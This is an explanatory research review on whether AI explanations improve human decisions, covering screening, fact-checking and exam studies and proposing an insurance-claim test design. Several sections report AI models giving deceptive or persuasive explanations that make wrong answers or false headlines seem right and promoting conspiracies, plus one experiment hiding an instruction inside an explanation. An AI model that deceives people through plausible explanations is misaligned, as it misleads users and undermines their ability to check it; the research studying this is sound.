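In September 2026, the technology site iStart published Heather Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which covers research by Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. The article reports that explanations can increase trust without increasing accuracy. It doesn't name the paper, but the sample and design match those of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025).

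MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, had to decide which entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge would advance. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 entries. GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each one. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation, and some also saw its written reasons, which the researchers call "narrative AI".

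Screeners made 3,002 decisions, or about 13 each. With AI, they were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone, reports that about 75% of decisions matched the AI's recommendation in both AI conditions, compared with 54% when screeners hadn't seen it. The 19% is probably a difference in percentage points, since a 19% relative increase from 54% would reach only about 64%.

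If overall agreement was about the same with and without explanations, the explanations must have had extra influence on only some recommendations. Wright's quotations from the newer version of the paper support this. Screeners who read reasons were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that a panel of four experts would have kept. Okoone adds that they also passed fewer entries that the panel would have rejected.

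Whether this is harmful depends on the purpose of the screening. In a competition that looks for unusual ideas, rejecting a good entry may be worse than passing a poor one, because the good entry loses its chance while the poor one wastes some time in the next round. A bank that screens payments for fraud might prefer more caution.

The two versions of the paper differ on whether screeners who saw explanations made better decisions than screeners without AI. The 2025 conference abstract reports that screeners did better with AI in both conditions, while the version that Wright quotes reports better decisions only with unexplained recommendations. In both versions, explanations did not improve accuracy over recommendations alone.

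The evidence therefore supports Wright's opening claim, that explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone, for good entries that the AI recommended rejecting. For decisions overall, the improvement was statistically clear in one condition and unclear in the other, which doesn't prove that the two conditions differ. The findings Wright quotes measure how often people complied with a recommendation, which isn't a direct measure of trust because people can comply with a recommendation without trusting it much.

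In these results, a "good" entry is one that the panel of four experts liked. Nobody yet knows which projects will succeed, so a screener who disagreed with both GPT-4 and the panel might still have been right.

The researchers found that persuasive written reasons, applied consistently across the judging criteria, led screeners to agree with the AI. They suggest that screeners took coherent reasons as a sign of a sound recommendation. GPT-4 could write coherent reasons for bad recommendations as well as good ones, and the screeners had little other information to judge by. An early proposal contains few facts that anyone can verify, so Fok and Weld would not expect an explanation to help screeners much.

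### Average effects across many experiments

These results vary so much that someone could cite a single experiment to support almost any view of explanations. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options.

In Haag's first comparison, with 4,589 participants, people who had AI advice and explanations did better on average than people who had no help. In the second, with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice produced only a small further gain. Most of the benefit in the first comparison therefore appears to come from the advice.

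The small average gain across the 27 articles may be an overestimate. Haag assessed each study for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort its results, and found that studies with a higher risk tended to report larger improvements.

An average also hides disagreement among the studies Haag discusses. Some found clear improvements, while others found none or even harm. In one, by Bauer and colleagues, explanations changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information, and their decisions got worse. Haag expected that the type of explanation might account for such differences, because a theory in information systems research holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits their task. But the effects of feature scores, similar examples and descriptions of what would change the AI's answer did not differ significantly.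 The theory could still be right, because the most suitable form may depend on the task, and averaging over tasks would hide this.

None of those three types is a free-text explanation, so the meta-analysis is good evidence about highlights and feature scores, but it isn't enough to determine whether sentences written by a language model help more or less.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, whether or not the AI gave explanations. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This does not contradict Haag, who compared people with and without help rather than comparing them with the AI alone.

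Combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy on decisions but did better on creative work such as writing. Adding the AI usually helped when people were more accurate than it, but adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was more accurate, which fits the team-accuracy formula. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

### How far these experiments measured plausibility

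Decision experiments measure how useful explanations are. Many don't also measure or vary how plausible the explanations seem, so they can't show whether plausibility is a good guide to usefulness. Jesus and colleagues, for instance, tested their explanations using decision time, accuracy and two measures of error, none of which measures how convincing an explanation seemed.

Bansal and colleagues came closer. They chose their combination of AI model and highlighting method partly because human judges had consistently ranked its explanations highest in an earlier comparison. They also had an expert pick out short, convincing phrases from the reviews to replace the AI's highlights. Neither kind of explanation brought a significant gain over a confidence score.

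At the end, participants said whether the AI and its explanations had helped them. For beer reviews, 53% found the expert's explanations useful and 38% found the AI's useful. For book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sources. The share who found the AI's assistance useful overall was also higher with the expert's adaptive explanations than with only a confidence score. It was 70% versus 57% for beer reviews, 65% versus 49% for book reviews and 63% versus 45% for the LSAT. Again, accuracy did not improve significantly.

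These ratings measure perceived helpfulness, which isn't quite the same as plausibility, and the researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance. Each participant also rated the whole experience only once, so the ratings can't show whether people accepted the particular wrong answers whose explanations they found most convincing.

A more direct test is to vary plausibility deliberately. Marusich, Bakdash and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave people language-model explanations written to be more or less persuasive. However persuasive they were, the explanations made no meaningful difference to people's accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. There was evidence that they increased reliance on the AI, both when its prediction was right and when it was wrong.

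## Experiments with explanations for wrong answers

Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive an explanation was. Other researchers have varied which answer an explanation argues for, or whether the explanation is true, and then measured what people believed or accepted. Their experiments test whether a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer look right.

### Arguments for and against everyday answers

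*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half from CommonsenseQA. For the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument that the answer was plausible and another that it was implausible. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". The argument in favour was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against was that people in many households share their bedrooms.

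Online participants read one or both arguments and rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They gave 3,000 ratings, which the researchers compared with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study without arguments. In both studies, people rated the answers, not the arguments.

| What people read | Social questions: right answer / wrong answer | CommonsenseQA: right answer / wrong answer |
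|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 / 2.34 | 4.35 / 2.41 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.84 / 2.81 | 3.91 / 2.86 |
| Argument against it | 2.72 / 1.85 | 3.28 / 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 / 2.39 | 3.70 / 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer clearly lowered its average rating, as reported in the abstract. The abstract also reports that arguments for an answer raised its average rating, but this held only for wrong answers, whose ratings rose by nearly half a point. Ratings of right answers fell, so the overall average barely changed.

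Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, listeners infer that it is only plausible. The rating scale may have encouraged this inference, because 3 was labelled "plausible", below "likely" and "very likely". The people who rated the answers without arguments took part in a separate study, so they may also have used the scale differently.

Without arguments, people rated right answers nearly two points above wrong ones. Every kind of argument narrowed that gap, to between 0.87 and 1.46 points, so people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They should have become better at this if the arguments had mainly supplied useful reminders. Some change in ratings is still reasonable, because everyday questions rarely have one certain answer and an argument can remind a reader of something relevant.

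This is a problem for anyone who uses plausibility ratings to evaluate explanations. Raters usually see the answer when they judge an explanation. If the explanation makes the answer seem more likely, it also changes the standard by which they judge the explanation. An explanation for a wrong answer could then get a high rating because it persuaded the rater. Palta and colleagues didn't collect ratings of the arguments, so their experiment doesn't show that this happens. Researchers could guard against it by asking raters for their own answer before showing them the explanation.

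Language models may be more easily swayed than people by arguments for wrong answers. The researchers also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 models, none newer than early 2025. Arguments in favour of an answer raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. They raised the models' ratings of right answers by less than half a point.

### Misleading explanations of news headlines

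People often can't tell whether a headline is true. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how explanations affect belief in headlines and trivia. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*.

The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

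Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively, so the verdict itself accounted for about 70% of the combined effect. These estimates appear to compare wrong verdicts with right ones, not with no verdict.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and it doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments. A person who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point when told it is true, but down three when told it is false. If people's initial ratings were mostly on the correct side, honest explanations had less room to change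 them.

Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when their reasons would not have established the verdict even if true. These explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than logically valid ones did. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deception than others. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation.

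The preprint mislabels one of its trivia examples. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If participants saw the item in this form, the trivia results contain at least one mislabelled answer, though the headline results don't depend on this item.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), language models that had to explain a wrong answer could make it look right to both people and model judges. Human and model ratings of individual items correlated only weakly, so a model judge may not identify the explanations most likely to mislead a person. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people reported almost the same trust after misleading explanations as after honest ones, so a trust rating would not have revealed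 which explanations were misleading. Most people based their trust on the explanation, not on facts or on the AI itself.

Models newer than GPT-3 can mislead people too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. The researchers conclude that people are not inherently less susceptible to a misleading AI than to an informative one. However, arguing against a theory produced more large changes of belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for one. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy. The study tested whole conversations, so the results may not apply to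 a short explanation beside an answer.

### Explanations of answers that people can't check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested secondary-school graduates on problems that few of them could solve alone, taken from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged whether eight answers by the model DeepSeek-R1 were correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

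The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text R1 had generated before its answer, and the third saw a summary of it. For the last two groups, another model wrote an explanation afterwards, either arguing that the answer was correct or giving reasons both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Explanations rated helpful |
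|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The detailed results don't support the abstract's claims that traces made people more likely to accept wrong answers and that only two-sided explanations helped them judge answers. Only the one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. Traces didn't change acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points, so people made as many correct judgments with traces as with two-sided explanations. Summaries lowered acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones.

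The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but the rate was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. The other groups ranged from 40.9% with two-sided explanations to 43.9% with one-sided ones.

Each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgments, and the main text gives no significance tests. The four-point rise in wrong answers accepted is about four judgments, so it could easily be due to chance. Even the seven-point fall with two-sided explanations is only about one standard error. There is better evidence that people accepted more right answers with traces, but this is still uncertain because each person contributed several judgments.

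After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after R1 had answered, and least often for R1's own trace. They also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw the one-sided explanations.

Within the trace group, people accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, but only 55.8% of those judgments were correct. When they did not find the trace helpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and were correct 66.7% of the time. With one-sided and two-sided explanations, by contrast, people judged more accurately when they found the explanation helpful. People rated helpfulness after making their judgment, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

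### When people ignored the explanations

A plausible explanation doesn't always change what people do. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of the song and made a choice. They then saw predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time, and could change their answers.

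Half of the participants also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations. ChatGPT wrote each one around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics, so the explanations were unrelated to how the predictions were made. Unlike typical placebo explanations, they made specific claims about the song. One attributed a song's predicted win to a line that suggested determination in the face of adversity and to the singer's emotive delivery.

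Seven people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten who saw no explanations. This difference was not statistically significant. On average, people in both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions (70% correct against 63%), which gave them more reason to keep their own answers. The study is therefore weak evidence that bogus explanations make people less likely to switch, but it does show that they don't always persuade people.

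The participants hadn't noticed the flaws in the explanations. Of the 23 who commented on how plausible they were, only two called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the researchers had said that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. Several thought the reasons plausible but doubted that the AI had enough information to predict the result. These people could find an explanation plausible without accepting its conclusion, perhaps because they had heard the song and already had an opinion.

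People may also barely read an explanation, so its content may not alert them to a mistake. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The researchers hid an instruction to choose a particular answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants they tested this way missed it. The AI had agreed with all of these participants' first choices on that case, so they had little reason to read on. But across the whole study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

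### What people say about trust and what they do

In the Eurovision study, people who saw bogus explanations switched no more often than the others but reported more trust in the AI. Their median trust score was −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for people who saw no explanations. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the difference is uncertain.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) examined the relationship in 300 people, again using predictions about students. The simulated AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants saw its advice immediately, while others had to make a first choice before seeing it. Half of each group also saw the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction.

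Stated trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the AI, partly because even people who distrust an AI agree with it when they reach the same answer themselves. Making a first choice increased overreliance in this experiment, although it is meant to stop people from following wrong advice. Explanations raised stated trust only among people who had made a first choice. An experiment that asked everyone or no one for a first choice could therefore have led to the wrong general conclusion about whether explanations build trust.

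Other studies find a closer connection. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice. They also used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An explanation that raises trust may therefore discourage the checking that would expose a wrong answer, although these correlations can't establish that.

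Ratings can contain information that behaviour doesn't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received no feedback relied on good and bad advisers alike, but their ratings still distinguished between them to some extent. So a poor rating may be worth investigating even if users keep accepting the advice. Even participants who had learned to rely on a model less were unsure whether its false claims were mistakes or the result of instructions to mislead them.

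### Explanations for both sides

An explanation that argues only for an answer can mislead people, and an obvious remedy is to also give them reasons against that answer. Of the five groups that judged exam answers, the group given two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers. Si and colleagues had also found that arguments on both sides reduced overreliance.

This protection also makes readers doubt more of the right answers. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, reading both arguments lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.75 points on social questions and 0.65 on CommonsenseQA, while the ratings of wrong answers hardly changed. People would have distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with no arguments. Compared with reading only the argument in favour, reading both helped them on CommonsenseQA but not on the social questions. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar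 trade-off when they explained two answers instead of one.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the exam experiment, people with two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers 11.1 percentage points less often than people with one-sided explanations, and right answers 6.3 points less often. Because half of the answers were wrong, they judged more answers correctly overall. If the same acceptance rates held for more accurate systems, both kinds of explanation would work equally well when the AI was right about 64% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would judge 71% of its answers correctly with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true of a medical diagnosis,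 but it isn't true of many everyday questions. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably accept more answers from an AI they knew to be accurate.

One way to reduce this drawback is to show reasons against an answer only when people are likely to accept it too readily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that gave these reasons when a user's trust in the AI was high. It also cites earlier studies in which people overrelied on the AI less when given such reasons than when given ordinary explanations.

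The remedy also depends on how good the reasons against an answer are. In one of the exam problems, R1 had calculated an integral correctly. The reasons against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, but didn't identify any that R1 had made. A language model can write a list like this about any calculation. It gives a reader who can't do the calculation a reason to be cautious in general, but no way to tell whether this answer is wrong.

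## How evaluation by use works and what is said against it

Most papers that propose a new explanation method don't test it on users. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 recent papers on explainable AI from three leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so these figures are approximate.

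They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three-quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately, although 44% didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, which could have skewed the answers in the methods' favour.

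Several recent papers argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them. They disagree about whether an explanation also has to be faithful.

### Actionability

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call research on how models work actionable if its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside the research. They grade such work by how precisely it specifies the action (concreteness) and how good the evidence is that the action helps (validation). A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Work on model editing scores high because researchers used findings about where a model stores facts to change individual facts without retraining the model, and measured the result.

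In much of their paper, they discuss developers who study a model's internals to improve it. They want methods for doing this compared with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt, and complain that researchers often compare explanation methods only with each other. The same complaint applies to explanations for users. If one kind of explanation helps doctors more than another, a hospital still doesn't know whether either is better than showing the relevant page of the patient's notes.

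Orgad and colleagues propose three criteria for explanations that people use when making decisions: they should improve performance on the task, be understandable to users, and change little between similar cases. They note that researchers often use plausibility to gauge whether lay people understand an explanation. Plausibility is a poor gauge, since anyone can understand the statement that an AI rejected an insurance claim because of the claimant's postcode, even if they find it unreasonable.

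Orgad and colleagues don't insist that every study have an immediate use. They accept the computer scientist David Bau's argument for curiosity-driven research, since nobody yet knows which findings will be useful.

### Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful

Orgad and colleagues list faithfulness as a criterion only for work that changes a model. A developer who misidentifies the part of a model that causes a fault will probably fail to fix it. They don't list faithfulness for explanations that help users make decisions, although one of their examples seems to require it. In that example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depended on clinically relevant features, and the radiologist can't reliably learn that from an unfaithful explanation.

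Moshkovitz and colleagues call faithfulness "typically necessary" but not sufficient. An explanation may truthfully tell a loan applicant that the model would have approved a younger person, but the applicant can't act on that. In a footnote, they allow an exception for people who only want to know whether to rely on a particular answer, but this exception covers most of the decision experiments described earlier.

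In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose testing explanations of medical images for consistency, then plausibility, then faithfulness. Only methods that pass all three tests would go on to a study of whether they help medical professionals. This order saves money because the first three tests can use existing data, but the plausibility test could eliminate valuable explanations. In one of their examples, a flawed classifier identifies sick patients from the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background would be faithful but implausible. It might not help with a diagnosis, but it would warn the hospital not to trust the classifier.

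Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models' self-explanations are highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very actionable. They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If both statements are true, people should not act on self-explanations until someone has shown that they are faithful. Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that existing tests can't show this. Deleting the words that an explanation names isn't a reliable way to find out whether they mattered, because a language model may change its answer over a comma, give different answers to the same prompt, or still judge a text's sentiment after researchers have deleted every word that expresses one.

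To address this, they suggest elsewhere in the paper that decision-makers should treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, not as accounts of the model's reasoning. A medical system, for example, could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI takes a similar view in a talk summarised by Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a research seminar. Clark defines an explanation as a well-founded argument for a conclusion, which need not describe how the model reached it.

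The two positions are compatible if evaluators separate an explanation's claims about the case from its claims about the model. Suppose an AI advises an insurer to reject a claim for water damage and writes, "The plumber's report describes a slow leak, and the policy excludes gradual damage. I gave these facts the most weight." The claims handler can check the first sentence against the report and the policy and, if it is correct, can safely act on it even if the AI actually relied on the postcode. Only the second sentence has to be faithful, and a developer would need it to be true to use it to correct the AI.

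Herrewijnen and colleagues' warning is therefore too strong for people who can check the argument themselves, but right for developers and auditors. Faithfulness still has some value for the person handling the claim, who would have a reason to look harder at the AI's advice if they knew it had relied on the postcode. The paper also reports no experiment, so we don't yet know whether people really weigh self-explanations as arguments.

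### Choosing a task

An experiment can't show that explanations help if people don't need help with the task. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, set out five conditions for a suitable task:

- People would want the model's answers in real life and act on them.
- The inputs resemble those that the model would receive in use.
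- The task takes people noticeable effort, or they are bad at it.
- A wrong decision could do some harm.
- The model is accurate enough to be worth consulting but not so accurate that it could work alone.

They applied the first four conditions to 53 datasets that researchers use to study explanations of text. Thirty met the first two conditions, and 17 of those also met the third. Only six involved more than minor harm, and two of those had faulty data, which left four. They then trained a model on each of the four to check the fifth condition, and one of the models was too inaccurate to be worth consulting.

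Several of the studies described earlier used CommonsenseQA, which fails the first condition because people don't need an AI to answer questions such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal. The dataset can still show how people react to arguments, but it is a poor guide to whether explanations help people at work. The researchers admit that they judged the severity of harm subjectively, so other people might draw up a slightly different list.

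One of the four datasets contains confidentiality agreements, each with statements that the agreement may support, contradict or not mention. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used it in an experiment with people who had a degree in law or administration and worked in legal roles. Participants had a few minutes to judge each statement and could choose to see the model's prediction and its confidence. Participants in two of the groups made a first judgement, then saw an explanation before giving a final answer.

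| What participants could see | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same, then highlighted words | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, then training examples that had influenced the model | 86.3% | 15.4% |

The researchers conclude that the explanations did not improve decisions. People in every group also scored at least 9.5 F1 points lower than the model alone. The large fall in the last column is probably based on very few judgements. The first two percentages match 7 out of 26 and 4 out of 27, and those totals fit the size of the groups and the model's error rate.

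The experiment's answer key also contained mistakes. In a follow-up, participants saw only statements that the model had supposedly got wrong. One of the researchers then reviewed 29 of these judgements and changed the official answer in 11 cases, after which the participants' F1 score rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. Mistakes in an answer key tend to be concentrated in cases where a good model seems to be wrong, which matter most for measuring overreliance.

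### Testing an AI that advises on insurance claims

Suppose an insurer's AI reads water damage claims and advises claims handlers whether to pay or reject them. The insurer wants to know whether to show the handlers the AI's explanations. The task meets the five conditions if the files are long, mistakes hurt customers or cost money, and the AI is good but fallible.

All the handlers in the test would have the full claim file and the AI's advice. Four groups would see the advice in different forms:

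| Group | What handlers see for one claim |
|---|---|
| Advice alone | "Reject" |
| Placebo | "Reject. This recommendation follows a full review of the claim and the policy." |
| Explanation | "Reject. The pipe had been leaking slowly for months, and the policy excludes gradual damage." |
| Source evidence | "Reject", with the relevant passages from the plumber's report and the policy |

If the real system displays a confidence score, all four groups should see it. Otherwise, an explanation might seem helpful only because it hints at how sure the AI is.

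1. The insurer collects several hundred closed claims. Two senior handlers decide independently what the right decision was, without seeing the AI's advice, and discuss any disagreements. They should not re-examine only the claims where the AI seems to be wrong, because corrections to those answers can only make the AI look better.
2. The insurer chooses how many claims with wrong advice to include. If the AI is usually right, a random sample will contain too few of its mistakes. Including extra ones gives a better measure of how often handlers catch them, but handlers who notice so many mistakes may trust the AI less than they would at work.
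3. It assigns each handler to one group at random. Handlers should not switch between groups, because those who had seen real explanations would recognise the placebos as empty. Each claim appears in all four groups, so no group gets easier claims.
4. For each claim, handlers choose to pay, reject or refer it to a colleague, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Without the option to refer, they would have to guess on claims they would normally pass on, which could exaggerate overreliance. A program records the time they take.
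5. The insurer compares the groups in ways it has chosen beforehand, so that it can't pick out whichever comparison happens to look good.

The main outcomes are accuracy when the advice is right, accuracy when it is wrong, time and confidence. If the AI is right in a share a of real claims, overall accuracy in real use is estimated as

a × accuracy on right advice + (1 − a) × accuracy on wrong advice.

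This corrects for the extra mistakes in the test. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged but saves two minutes per claim is also useful. A rise in confidence is an improvement only if it is larger for correct decisions than for incorrect ones.

If handlers in the placebo group do as well as those with real explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping. Source evidence can help handlers catch errors in an explanation. Suppose the plumber had actually written that the pipe burst suddenly and that the old damp came from a window. The explanation would sound just as reasonable, but a handler who saw the passage might notice the mistake. If source evidence helps handlers at least as much as the explanation does, the insurer could show the passages and leave out the AI's reasons.

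After making each decision, handlers could also rate how convincing they found the explanation. The insurer could then check whether these ratings predict which explanations help, and therefore whether it can use ratings to choose between later versions.

This design doesn't show whether the AI's advice is worth having. To test that, the insurer would need a fifth group that receives no advice.

### What the test costs

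Suppose handlers with advice alone decide 75% of claims correctly, and the insurer wants to detect a rise to 80%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The standard approximation for the number of judgements needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

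where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 coming from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For 75% and 80%,

n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.05² ≈ 1,091,

or about 1,100 judgements in each group.

Ratings need far fewer. To detect a difference of half a point on a five-point scale, when individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the formula is

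n = 7.85 × 2 × 1² / 0.5² ≈ 63.

This helps to explain why ratings are popular, but the comparison is a little unfair because half a point is half a standard deviation, while a rise from 75% to 80% is about 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting an equally small change in ratings would also take about 1,100 ratings per group, and detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 90% would take only about 60 judgements. Tests of accuracy need many judgements mainly because the improvements worth finding are small.

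The figure of 1,100 also assumes that the judgements are independent, which would require 1,100 handlers per group with one claim each. In practice, each handler would judge many claims, and a careful handler tends to be careful every time. The usual correction multiplies the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per handler and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same handler. With 20 claims each and a modest correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group would need about 2,130 judgements from 107 handlers.

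In the contract experiment, people took an average of 212 seconds per judgement. At that speed, four groups would need about 500 hours of handlers' time. For an insurer that decides 100,000 such claims a year, a five-percentage-point improvement in accuracy would mean 5,000 more correct decisions, so the test could easily be worth the money. Few academic researchers could afford it or find 430 claims handlers.

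Measuring how well people catch the AI's mistakes is even harder. To detect a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% when the advice is wrong, the insurer would need about 385 judgements of wrong advice per group, again assuming the judgements are independent. That requires more than 1,900 judgements per group if one piece of advice in five is wrong, or 770 if half of it is wrong.

Most existing experiments are too small to find such differences. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues collected 1,108 judgements, divided among five groups of about 220. Even if the judgements had been independent, they would have had a good chance of detecting a rise from 75% only if it was at least ten or eleven percentage points. Their result is evidence against a large benefit from the explanations but not against a small one.

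### Objections to evaluation by use

A common objection is that the results apply only to the task, users and AI in the experiment. An explanation that helps new claims handlers may waste the time of experienced ones, and a new version of the AI may make different mistakes. On the contract dataset, an older model had an average F1 score of 59.6% for statements that an agreement supported or contradicted, while the model that Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained reached 84.1%. This improvement made it seem reasonable to consult a model on a task where doing so had made little sense before. Current models may well be so accurate that the task no longer meets the fifth condition.

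This limitation is real, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept it by rejecting a single universal benchmark. But ratings have it too, since they vary with the rater's expertise and the wording of the question. An insurer testing its own handlers also loses little if the result doesn't apply to hospitals. The insurer can use the separate accuracy figures for right and wrong advice to estimate the effect of a more accurate AI, as long as handlers respond to its advice in the same way. It would still have to repeat the test after a major change.

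Another objection is that an explanation can seem useful when it is only persuasive. Suppose the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 claims. With advice alone, handlers decide 810 of those 900 correctly and catch 60 of the AI's 100 mistakes, for an overall accuracy of 87%. With a persuasive explanation added, they decide 864 of the 900 correctly and catch 25 of the mistakes. Overall accuracy rises to 88.9%, but handlers miss 75 mistakes instead of 40.

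Reporting the two kinds of accuracy separately reveals this. So does a comparison with the AI alone, because handlers who accepted every recommendation would be right 90% of the time. The placebo group helps less, since a real explanation may be more persuasive than an empty one. The figures also don't show whether the change is an improvement. If most of the missed mistakes are wrongly rejected claims, customers lose money they are owed, and the insurer has to decide how many extra correct decisions would justify that.

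Some people need a faithful explanation, whatever its effect on the handlers' accuracy. Suppose the insurer tells a customer that it rejected their claim because of a slow leak, and the customer pays a second plumber to show that the pipe burst suddenly. If the AI had relied on the postcode instead, the plumber's evidence wouldn't change its advice. The customer would have wasted their money and would never learn the real reason, which they might have challenged as unfair. The insurer's test wouldn't detect this harm, because it measures only what handlers do.

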